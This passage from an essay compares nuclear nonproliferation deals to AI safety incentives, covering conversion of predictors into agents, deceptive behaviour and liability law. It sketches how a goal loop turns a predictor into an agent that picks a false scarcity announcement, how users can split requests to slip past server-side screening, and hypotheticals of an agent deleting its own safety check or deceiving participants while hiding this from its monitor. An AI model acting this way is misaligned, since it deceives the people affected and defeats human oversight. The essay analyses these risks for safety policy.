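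The National Academies suggested that the six American reactors then on the conversion list switch to 45%-enriched fuel while they waited for LEU, which they could have done with no loss of performance. Alan Kuperman, who coordinates the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project, objected that operators would be reluctant to change fuels twice and that somebody might build new reactors for the 45% fuel. A halfway measure can delay the full one, and the two sides disagreed about whether the interim switch would eventually remove more weapons-grade fuel than waiting for LEU.

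Russia's reactors show that technical difficulty isn't the only obstacle. Joint studies with the United States found that most of the domestic Russian reactors they examined could be converted, yet Russia had converted only one by the end of 2014. According to the National Academies, the Russian government did not consider converting the rest a priority. But it had converted all the reactors it had built outside the former Soviet Union. This resembles the Soviet policy of exporting the VVER while building the RBMK at home.

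### A norm that its founder may weaken

The programme also changed what people build. *Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), a conference paper, says that virtually all new research reactors are designed for LEU. Makers of molybdenum-99, an isotope used in millions of medical scans a year, have also switched to LEU. According to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), they used about 40–50 kg of HEU a year around 2000, more than enough for one bomb, and the major producers now use none.

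NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says 25 countries have removed all their highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium over the past two decades, including Ukraine. If Ukraine had kept its HEU, the sites that held it could now be caught up in the war with Russia.

But the United States is planning a new experimental reactor that uses HEU, the Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment in Idaho. The Arms Control Association reports that the reactor would use more than 600 kg, which critics say is enough for dozens of weapons, and that the Energy Department rejected an appeal from 20 experts to reconsider. According to Physics Today's *DOE plans bomb-grade uranium fuel for Idaho reactor*, the department defended the plan by noting that this reactor would run for only six months, while most research reactors run for decades. DOE Office of Nuclear Energy's *Idaho National Lab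 Creates First Batch of Fuel* (2025) announced the first of more than 70 batches of fuel for the reactor.

This reactor's short running time limits how long its fuel needs guarding, but it doesn't resolve the critics' worry about precedent. The United States will find it harder to tell other governments that they can do without HEU when it has made an exception for itself.

### Light-water reactors for North Korea

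In 1994 North Korea had a working reactor at Yongbyon that could generate 5 megawatts of electricity, and it was building two more, of 50 and 200 megawatts. All three designs used graphite as a moderator and natural uranium as fuel, which made them well suited to producing plutonium. The country could mine its own uranium, so no foreign supplier could cut off the fuel. It also had a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. That spring, operators unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, and American officials considered attacking the site.

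The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October instead. Its main terms were:

- North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and the separation plant, with IAEA inspectors watching, and store the 8,000 rods without extracting the plutonium.
- The United States would organise the supply of light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, with 2003 as the target date.
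- Until the first of these was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year to replace the energy it was giving up.
- North Korea would accept full inspection of its nuclear past before the most important reactor parts arrived, and would dismantle the graphite reactors by the time the project was complete.
- Both sides would move towards normal political and economic relations.

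South Korea agreed to pay about 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion for the reactors, and Japan promised about $1 billion. The United States paid for much of the oil. The light-water reactors would run on imported LEU, so the suppliers could stop deliveries if North Korea broke the agreement. (Whether such reactors can themselves help a country make bombs is a matter for the next section.)

The project soon fell behind. North Korea at first refused to accept a South Korean design. Work was also delayed after a North Korean submarine ran aground in the South in 1996 and after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. Republicans who opposed the deal had won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, and the oil often arrived late. Workers didn't pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002, a few months before the target completion date.

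Meanwhile, North Korea had begun acquiring enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which offered a second way to make a bomb, without a reactor. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea about this and came away believing that it had admitted to an enrichment programme, which it later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries the following month. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, restarted the small reactor and extracted plutonium from the stored rods. The partners formally ended the light-water project in 2006, with about a third of the work done. A few months later, on 9 October, North Korea tested its first bomb.

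### Who broke the bargain?

One explanation is that North Korea never meant to give up nuclear weapons and used the agreement to collect oil while it developed another route to them. Its purchases of enrichment equipment fit this account, as does the hall of centrifuges it showed American visitors in 2010.

Another explanation is that the United States failed to keep its side of the deal. The reactors were years late, most economic sanctions stayed in place until 2000, and the two countries never exchanged ambassadors. On this view, North Korea started enriching as insurance against a partner it had reason to distrust. Its dealings with Khan seem to have grown in the second half of the 1990s, after some of the delays but well before the reactors' target date, so the timing fits either explanation.

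People also disagree about whether the Bush administration should have walked away from the agreement in 2002. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, saw the enrichment finding as grounds for ending the agreement, which he had always opposed. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was among the visitors in 2010, thinks walking away was a serious mistake because it gave up a working freeze on plutonium over an enrichment programme that was still far from producing a bomb. Hecker's point is strong whatever North Korea originally intended, because the bomb it tested in 2006 used plutonium that it could extract only after the freeze ended.

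The freeze also had a lasting benefit. North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and the two half-built reactors deteriorated so badly that it never finished them. American officials had expected those two to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. North Korea never received a light-water reactor, so this benefit came from the freeze and the oil. Nobody knows whether delivering one would have persuaded North Korea to dismantle its other reactors.

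### A redesigned reactor at Arak

Iran started building a heavy-water reactor near Arak in 2004. It said the reactor would make medical isotopes and replace an ageing research reactor in Tehran. The design used natural uranium and had a thermal power of 40 megawatts, enough to make about 8–10 kg of plutonium a year. That could supply one or two bombs, if Iran also built a plant to separate the plutonium.

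Iran agreed to rebuild the reactor to a different design under the July 2015 nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The new design would run at no more than 20 megawatts on uranium enriched to 3.67%. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Halving the reactor's power reduces the number of neutrons, and using enriched fuel means the core needs much less uranium-238. Together the changes would cut plutonium production to about a kilogram a year, while leaving enough neutrons for isotopes and research. Iran also promised to send all the used fuel abroad and not to separate plutonium for at least 15 years.

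Unlike North Korea, Iran had to disable the dangerous reactor before it received most of its reward. In January 2016 its engineers removed the calandria, the vessel that would have held the core, and filled its tubes with concrete. After the IAEA confirmed this, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions. China took a leading role in redesigning the reactor.

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. For two more years it issued waivers that let foreign companies keep helping at Arak, then ended them. Iran continued the project slowly on its own. In 2019 the head of its atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, said Iran had secretly bought a spare set of the tubes before filling the originals with concrete. If that was true, the concrete had made the old design harder to complete, but not impossible.

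Iran's most immediate route to a bomb was enriching uranium, rather than producing plutonium at Arak. From 2019 it exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment, and by June 2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level used in weapons. That month Israel bombed the redesigned Arak reactor, which was unfinished and has never run, saying that it wanted to stop Iran from restoring it for plutonium production. The IAEA reported that the building contained no nuclear material. United Nations sanctions returned in September, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions no longer applied.

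### Comparing the bargains

| | Research reactors | North Korea | Arak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the substitute serve the owner's real purpose? | Usually, except where the available fuel was too weak | It could have supplied electricity, but not bombs | It could have supplied isotopes, but not much plutonium |
| Who bore the cost? | Mostly governments, led by the United States | South Korea, Japan and the United States | Largely Iran, which received relief from sanctions |
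| Could others check compliance? | Yes, by tracking fuel | Yes at Yongbyon, but not at hidden sites | Yes for the core vessel, but not for hidden spares |
| Did the dangerous option stay open? | Closed where the HEU left and no one would supply more | Yes, the reactor and the used fuel stayed in the country | Partly, and enrichment offered another route |

The owner's purpose seems to explain most of the difference. A research reactor's operator wants neutrons, and the fuel's potential use in a bomb is an unwanted side effect. The operator therefore loses nothing they value by switching to a substitute that supplies the same neutrons. North Korea may have wanted electricity, but it also wanted protection from the United States, which a power station can't provide. (It would have struggled even to use the electricity, because its grid was too weak for reactors of that size.) Iran may have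 valued the ability to make a bomb quickly, whether or not it had decided to make one.

AI developers could resemble either kind of owner. A company that wants to sell engineering work has no use for an agent's tendency to deceive people, so it might accept a safer system that does the work almost as well. A company or government that wants decisive power over its rivals might build the system for its most dangerous capabilities, in which case a safer design without them would not be a substitute.

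Generous funding wasn't enough when the safer technology didn't suit the owner's purpose. North Korea was offered reactors worth billions of dollars almost for free, while Bavaria is paying to convert FRM II even though this will reduce its performance somewhat. But the faster conversions after 2004 suggest that money did help where the technology already suited the owner's purpose.

Compliance was easiest to check when the dangerous technology was a physical object in a known place. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a fuel element, seal a reactor, or confirm that a reactor vessel has been filled with concrete. But they missed undeclared activities. North Korea bought its enrichment equipment while inspectors at Yongbyon were correctly reporting that the freeze was holding.

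The research-reactor programme also made it harder to return to the dangerous option. Once an operator has switched fuels and sent its HEU away, it can go back only if a supplier is willing to provide more. North Korea kept its old reactor intact while it waited for the new ones, so it could restart it within months. Iran gave up its core vessel first, then lost much of the expected benefit when the United States left the deal. Even if the reactor exchanges had gone perfectly, both governments would still have had centrifuges, which can make bomb material without a reactor.

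## Can a safe technology be turned into the dangerous one?

The light-water reactors that the United States promised North Korea could also have helped it make a bomb. All uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium, and a large light-water reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms a year, many times what the original reactor at Arak would have made. Light-water reactors are harder to misuse than graphite ones because the plutonium in their used fuel is usually less suitable for weapons, and because operators have to shut the reactor down to remove the fuel, which inspectors are likely to notice. A determined government could still misuse one. A safer AI design would have the same weakness if somebody could convert it into an unsafe one.

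### What power stations and bombs have in common

An enrichment plant makes the fuel for a light-water reactor, and the same machines can make bomb material. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To make fuel that is 4% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving 175. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. (Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way.) By the measure engineers use for enrichment work, making reactor fuel takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make bomb-grade uranium.

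A government could also make a bomb with plutonium from used reactor fuel. Reprocessing plants separate out this plutonium chemically so that operators can recycle it into new fuel. Reactors need physicists and engineers too, and their training would be useful in a weapons programme.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller describes two further links that other researchers have proposed. A nuclear energy agency may lobby for weapons to increase its own budget or prestige. A government with a civil programme has an innocent explanation for buying suspicious equipment abroad.

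### The bargain over peaceful use

After Eisenhower's 1953 speech, the United States began supplying other countries with reactors, fuel and training under a policy known as Atoms for Peace. In return, these countries promised to use what they received only for peaceful purposes and to accept inspections. American officials expected this exchange to give them influence. Miller quotes a 1957 National Security Council report, which argued that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries readier to accept such safeguards.

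The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended the bargain to most of the world in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The treaty in turn recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. (The five countries that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate towards disarmament.)

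That right can extend to enrichment and reprocessing, so a country can build an enrichment plant openly, stop just short of making bomb material, and leave the treaty with three months' notice. The United States has tried to narrow this loophole in some of its trade agreements. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes deals with the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later with Taiwan, in which both agreed to give up making nuclear fuel. They can still use nuclear power, while the part of the technology that is easiest to misuse stays abroad.

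### Does civil nuclear help spread the bomb?

The bargain failed with India, which in 1974 tested a nuclear explosive containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. We can't tell from one case whether civilian nuclear help usually makes weapons more likely, and two political scientists who studied the wider record disagreed.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) statistically analyzed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that receiving civil nuclear help makes a country more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor, had this effect. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

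Miller asked the narrower question of whether countries with power reactors are more likely to start a weapons programme. He used data on every country in every year from 1954 to 2000.

| What counts as an energy programme | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme without one | Yearly chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

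The second row is based on only about 15 new weapons programmes, so it is less worrying than it looks. Only one of them began in a country with a working power reactor, or four if we include countries with reactors under construction.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. When Miller adjusted for this, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries that had or were building reactors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The odds were about seven times as high in countries with a basic industrial capacity. In seven of his nine statistical models, countries with nuclear energy programmes had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons.

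Energy programmes made little clear difference to success either. Of nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme, four acquired them, compared with three of eight that had none. One of those three is North Korea, and if its unfinished light-water reactors count as an energy programme, the success rates become 50% with a programme and 29% without. Seventeen cases are too few to establish whether energy programmes affect success.

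Miller's explanation is that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies watch reactors closely. In 60 declassified American assessments of weapons programmes, analysts underestimated the country's progress 15% of the time if it had an energy programme and 52% if it didn't. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes weren't much more accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' progress far more often. But a government that fears a bomb will probably act sooner if it overestimates progress than if it underestimates it. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with an energy programme sought weapons, and in 9% of the years in which a country without one did.

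Countries with reactors also have more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power stations but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors. At a 1977 meeting about American demands, most of the Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept them. They expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy programme, then found that the programme depended on American materials that came with conditions. Miller acknowledges that these were easy cases, since both governments were on good terms with Washington.

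### How both findings could be right

Fuhrmann counted civil nuclear cooperation agreements, while Miller counted nuclear energy programmes. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, sought nuclear weapons at some point. Miller's data classes these five as countries that pursued a bomb without an energy programme. If the cooperation came first, each case supports Fuhrmann's conclusion without counting against Miller's.

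A small amount of help may therefore be more dangerous than a lot. A country that gets training and a research reactor gains useful skills without coming to depend on foreign fuel for its electricity. A country with a dozen power stations has more skills, but it also has more inspectors and more to lose.

Part of Fuhrmann's result could also reflect reverse causation, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign cooperation agreements. Miller's data are consistent with a moderate effect. A 40% increase in the odds would matter for a weapon this destructive, even if 15 cases are too few to confirm it.

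Miller attributes the restraint largely to governments that saw the danger early and worked to contain it. His finding therefore comes from reactors that were inspected and whose suppliers could cut off the fuel. It doesn't show that reactors would have been equally harmless if anyone could have bought one without conditions.

In a 2021 blog post comparing AI to nuclear technology, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued that no amount of good applications makes up for bad ones. Even if nuclear power were perfectly clean and safe, she wrote, the world would still have to regulate nuclear weapons and try to prevent nuclear war. She added that good uses can also have hazardous by-products. In AI, she is concerned about the ability to identify who will vote for whom or who is likely to start an opposition party.

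A cure for cancer would not make a dangerous AI agent any less dangerous. But civilian nuclear power sometimes helped restrain nuclear weapons programs, because suppliers could put pressure on countries that wanted electricity.

### From predictor to agent in five steps

Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Suppose that somebody has such a predictor and wants an agent that will sell out a concert. They can write an ordinary program that does the following:

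1. Store the goal and a log of everything that has happened so far.
2. Ask the predictor what a skilled promoter might try next.
3. For each suggestion, ask how likely the concert is to sell out if the program carries it out.
4. Carry out the suggestion with the highest probability, for example by sending an email or buying an advertisement.
5. Add the result to the log and return to step 2.

If *G* is the goal, *h* the log and *a* a possible action, the program always chooses

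the action *a* that makes Q(*G* | *h*, *a*) largest

where Q is the predictor's probability, as before. Say the predictor gives a 55% chance of selling out after a discount, 60% after a radio advertisement, and 75% after a false announcement that only a few tickets are left. The program makes the false announcement. All three numbers can be honest and accurate, and nobody has trained the predictor to deceive anyone. The deception comes from a rule that picks the largest number.

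*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this kind of conversion. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and a goal. The predictor already has the intelligence, step 1 supplies a goal, and step 4 supplies the ability to act. The log adds a lasting memory, which Scientist AI is designed without so that each question starts afresh.

In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer published AutoGPT, which put the model in a loop of this sort and gave it internet access. AutoGPT often got stuck repeating itself, and the agents of 2026 have had a lot of extra training to make them reliable. Putting a predictor in a loop makes an agent, but not necessarily one that could compete with agents trained this way, though a much better predictor would presumably make a much better agent.

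### What Bengio and his critics say

Bengio and his co-authors acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. As a technical safeguard, they propose having another copy of Scientist AI screen each question and answer. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties. They also expect that regulation won't stop every hostile actor, which is one reason they think humanity might one day need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself.

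The newer version of the design has a loop of its own. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a separate program, called a scaffold, that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. Before an action goes ahead, another part of the system compares its predicted consequences with safety limits. In the concert example, this would be an extra check between steps 3 and 4 that might reject any action with more than a 1% chance of deceiving customers.

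Much of the safety therefore depends on the code around the predictor. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that Bengio and colleagues want this code to follow rules its builders wrote in advance. The paper suggests a more cautious check for cases where the predictor can give only a range. If the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 3% and the limit is 1%, the system should use the 3% figure and hold back or defer the decision. Such rules help a developer who wants to be careful, but someone with their own copy of the predictor can delete the check.

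Keeping the predictor on the developer's servers would make this harder, because the developer could refuse suspicious requests. But a user could split a plan into questions that each look harmless. For example, asking how customers would react to an announcement about scarce tickets is ordinary market research.

A predictor might also influence the world even if nobody builds a loop. If it forecasts an election, the forecast may change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. The 2025 paper proposes asking the predictor what would happen if nobody ever saw its forecast. It also argues that training is unlikely to favour a theory of the world with a hidden goal inside it, because the design assigns higher initial probability to shorter theories. Ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before the data are considered.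 The need to predict people who scheme weakens this argument, as it does LawZero's inequality.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an AI safety forum, raises a different problem. If somebody asks the predictor how to cure cancer, the answer may be a series of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The predictor could give this answer without having any goals, as long as it was right about what works.

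The post also makes a stronger version of Gwern's argument about learning, claiming that a system often can't tell which of two things causes the other unless it acts. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Bengio and his co-authors propose that Scientist AI suggest the experiments that would most reduce its uncertainty, and that people carry them out. This is still a loop, but humans perform step 4 and can refuse an experiment if they recognise that it is dangerous.

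### A dangerous answer to an innocent question

People don't always recognise that a safe technology can be turned into a dangerous one. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, and he shares it online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have told him that it could. Before long, anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

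Nobody in this story builds an agent or means any harm. Wentworth concludes that a tool whose safety depends on its users asking the right questions isn't safe, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems that people don't fully understand. He compares it to a table saw. Some saws stop when the blade touches skin, and he thinks AI designers will have to build in similar protection. Limiting access to a few well-meaning people would be necessary but not enough, since they could make the same mistake.

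Rohin Shah, later lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, objected in the comments that nothing is inherently safe. He wrote that the usual argument for tools is that they don't work against their users, which Wentworth's story doesn't contradict. Wentworth replied that a designer who solves a safety problem takes the risk once, instead of leaving users to take it with every use. Shah answered that people learn from accidents, so the risk per use should keep falling.

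The long-term risk depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls. If there is a 10% chance of disaster every year for 20 years, the chance of at least one is 88%. If the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves each year, the chance of ever having a disaster is only about 19%. Learning from accidents works well for table saws, but it may not be acceptable for garage bombs because even the first accident could be too harmful.

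Another commenter, Donald Hobson, pointed out that a model that imitates human writing might be especially likely to give the dangerous answer. If 99% of the people who could invent the generator saw the danger and stayed silent, the careless 1% would write all the articles explaining how to build it, and a model continuing such an article would be imitating them. LawZero's scheme, which separates what is true from what people write, should avoid this bias. It wouldn't help if a user asks for a true answer but doesn't think to ask what else the design can do.

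### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Readers discussing Wentworth's story also touched on an important difference between bombs and software. One mentioned John Coster-Mullen, a truck driver who built a replica of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Another pointed out that the replica contained no uranium-235, so it wasn't a weapon. Coster-Mullen said that making the nuclear fuel is the hard part and takes a nation-state.

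The hard part of making an AI is training the model, and anyone who has the resulting file can copy it. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that making one nuclear weapon in a laboratory doesn't let anyone deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Copies of an AI still need chips to run on, but they don't need another training run.

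Copying also removes much of the pressure that Miller thinks held governments back. Taiwan needed regular deliveries of fuel, so the United States could threaten to stop them. Somebody who has downloaded a predictor needs nothing more from its developer. But a company that keeps its predictor on its own servers can still cut off a customer.

The largest AI training runs need data centres that, like reactors, are hard to hide, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a predictor or an agent. Someone could later convert a predictor into an agent with a few pages of code on a laptop. Parts of the nuclear industry are easy to hide too. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp which found that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

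Nuclear engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, although the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted. AI developers, by contrast, often learn what a model can do only by testing it, and the result depends partly on the scaffold around it. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they cannot measure how close a predictor is to becoming a dangerous agent.

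Nuclear weapons also cannot plan or act by themselves. A government that wants a bomb has to work towards one for years, during which others can discover the programme and try to stop it. An agent made from a predictor, however, could take further steps by itself, such as copying its files to other computers or removing the safety check from its own scaffold. One careless conversion might then be enough to create the danger, even if the person responsible changed their mind the next day.

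## Which incentives would make the safer design the better choice?

A government can influence an AI developer's choice without banning either design, by making the unsafe one more expensive or the safer one more profitable. In the earlier example with invented figures, switching to the safer design would reduce developer B's expected loss from a catastrophe by $9 billion but cost it $20 billion. An incentive would have to make up the $11 billion difference.

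### Making the builder pay

In most American lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to show that somebody was careless. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that this won't work for advanced AI because nobody fully understands how the systems operate, several companies may have helped to build one, and a fine that arrives years later hardly matters to a very large company. He wants legislation to impose strict liability on anyone who builds or runs a system that is highly general, capable and autonomous. The developer would pay for the harm its system does even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. American law already treats companies that transport explosives or infectious agents this way.

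Liability would also be *joint and several*. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it, a third sells it, and the product does $3 billion of harm. The victims could collect all $3 billion from any one of the three, which could then sue the others for their shares, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A rich developer therefore couldn't avoid paying by leaving sales to a small company with no money.

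Aguirre combines this with *safe harbours*, provisions that give lighter liability to those who meet stated conditions. According to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, ordinary fault-based liability would apply to a system that is any of the following:

- small, using at least ten times less compute than the legal maximum Aguirre proposes;
- weak, which roughly means worse than human experts at its intended tasks;
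- narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks;
- passive, meaning that it can do very little without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification";
- guaranteed to be safe, secure and controllable, by a proof or by a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

To claim a safe harbour, the developer would submit a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) to an agency or an accredited auditor. Credible estimates would be enough for the compute condition. A judge could also order a developer to stop work that clearly endangered the public.

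Tool AI fits these conditions easily, since Aguirre defined it by the same three properties. A Safeguarded AI controller could qualify on the basis of its guarantee if the auditor accepted its model of the world. Scientist AI is a harder case because a few pages of code can turn its predictor, which is passive as designed, into an agent. A version that anybody can download might therefore fail the test of modest modification. A predictor that stays on its developer's servers would be more likely to qualify.

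### How strict liability changes the choice

Suppose that B's unsafe design also has a 30% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 billion of harm to other people, and that the safer design has a 3% chance. Victims who have to prove fault succeed one time in five. (These figures are invented too.)

| Liability rule | Expected damages, unsafe design | Expected damages, safer design | Saved by switching |
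|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based for both designs | $3 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Strict for both designs | $15 billion | $1.5 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Strict, with a safe harbour for the safer design | $15 billion | $0.3 billion | $14.7 billion |

With the $9 billion added, switching saves B $11.7 billion under fault-based liability, $22.5 billion under strict liability and $23.7 billion under strict liability with a safe harbour. B therefore keeps the unsafe design under the first rule and gives it up under the other two. The safe harbour would change B's choice only if the safety tax were between $22.5 billion and $23.7 billion. It would also leave most victims of the safer design without compensation and give its developer less reason to keep improving it.

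Showing that a safer design is feasible could increase B's liability even without new legislation. In many American states, people who sue over a product's design have to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer one. This is hard to prove while every company builds powerful agents in much the same way, but a lawyer could point to a working Scientist AI. Courts haven't settled how far AI models count as products, so this effect is uncertain.

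Fault-based liability is less useful for getting safer designs invented. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a company can meet a standard of reasonable care by following established practice. Only strict liability gives it a reason to look for precautions nobody uses yet.

### A catastrophe that nobody can pay for

Strict liability left the $9 billion unchanged. B would already lose its entire $500 billion in a catastrophe, so an order to pay $50 trillion in damages would make no difference to it. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. A bad enough disaster might also leave no court to sue in.

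Insurance is one reply to this objection, but the amount insurers can cover is also limited. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Weil put the usual maximum at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the value American regulators place on a life.

Even limited insurance would add a second estimate of the risk. If B believes that the chance of the smaller accident is 3% rather than 30%, it expects to pay only $1.5 billion under strict liability and keeps the unsafe design. An insurer that believes the chance is 30% will charge a premium based on that figure, whatever B thinks. Weil therefore wants the law to require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer's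 investors put up the money themselves.

This insurance mostly doesn't exist. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions in the general liability policies that American insurers had filed by mid-2026. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that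 Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

Existing insurance policies may slightly favour narrow tools over general agents. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, a condition that a narrow tool meets more easily. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which would rule out most powerful models of any design.

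Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks developers won't buy enough catastrophe cover unless the law makes them. He recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, with a specialised insurer that is ideally a mutual, meaning that the developers own it together. B's rivals would then help pay for B's accidents and would want to know how B builds its systems. Developers couldn't satisfy the mandate with insurers that they own individually. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says didn't fund the research.)

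Trout also suggests that the government could insure against disasters too large for the market and charge according to the risk. With B's figures, a premium equal to the expected harm would be $1 trillion for the unsafe design and $100 billion for the safer one, so B could afford only the safer one. Some people in the industry have asked for a government backstop. If it were free, developers would have less reason to switch to the safer design, because the backstop would protect them from part of the loss they would otherwise face.

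### Personal liability and near misses

Aguirre would also make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. They can't pay for a catastrophe either, but the prospect of prison might influence them more than a fine on their company. This liability again depends on fault, so an executive who sincerely believed the design was safe might escape it. That defence would be weaker if engineers had shown the executive a safer design and the executive had rejected it to save money.

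Weil has a different answer, which is to collect for the catastrophe before it happens. He imagines an AI that is running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the humans and from the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is

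0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The jury's estimate would be rough, but Weil argues that errors matter little as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Juries would also know more than a regulator writing rules beforehand, since they would have seen how the system failed. However, American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times the actual harm, whereas this one would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, but legislation would be quicker and clearer.

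The $2 billion award is the right amount only if every deployment this risky leads to such a lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the jury would have to award $20 billion to compensate. B's unsafe design carries an expected harm of $1 trillion, which B couldn't pay even without that tenfold increase. Near-miss damages therefore extend liability to much larger risks, but not to the largest.

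They also require near misses. Weil acknowledges that a developer has little to fear from the courts if its dangerous system is unlikely to fail in a small way first. A system that behaved well until it could do great harm would be an example. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. A reply to this objection in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes setting damages highest where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. In the clinical trial, for instance, a developer that only blocked lies to patients would have done less to reduce that risk than one that stopped the system from deceiving its monitor.

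Courts can't do much about racing either. If one laboratory's progress leads others to cut corners, LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it neither appropriate nor feasible to make the first laboratory pay for the resulting harm.

Aguirre and Weil disagree about how much to rely on liability. Aguirre thinks regulation is the proper way to prevent large-scale harm, but it takes years, so he sees liability mainly as a fast first step. Weil wants to rely mainly on liability, because nobody yet knows which rules would make a very capable system safe. He has a good case for accidents that companies can pay for, but his own list of exceptions supports Aguirre on accidents they can't.

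### Cheaper compute

A government could instead help developers afford safety, for instance by subsidising their compute. The model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* shows how this can go wrong. Each developer buys compute and divides it between safety (*X*ₛ) and performance (*X*ₚ). Its performance *p* and its odds *s* of not causing a disaster are

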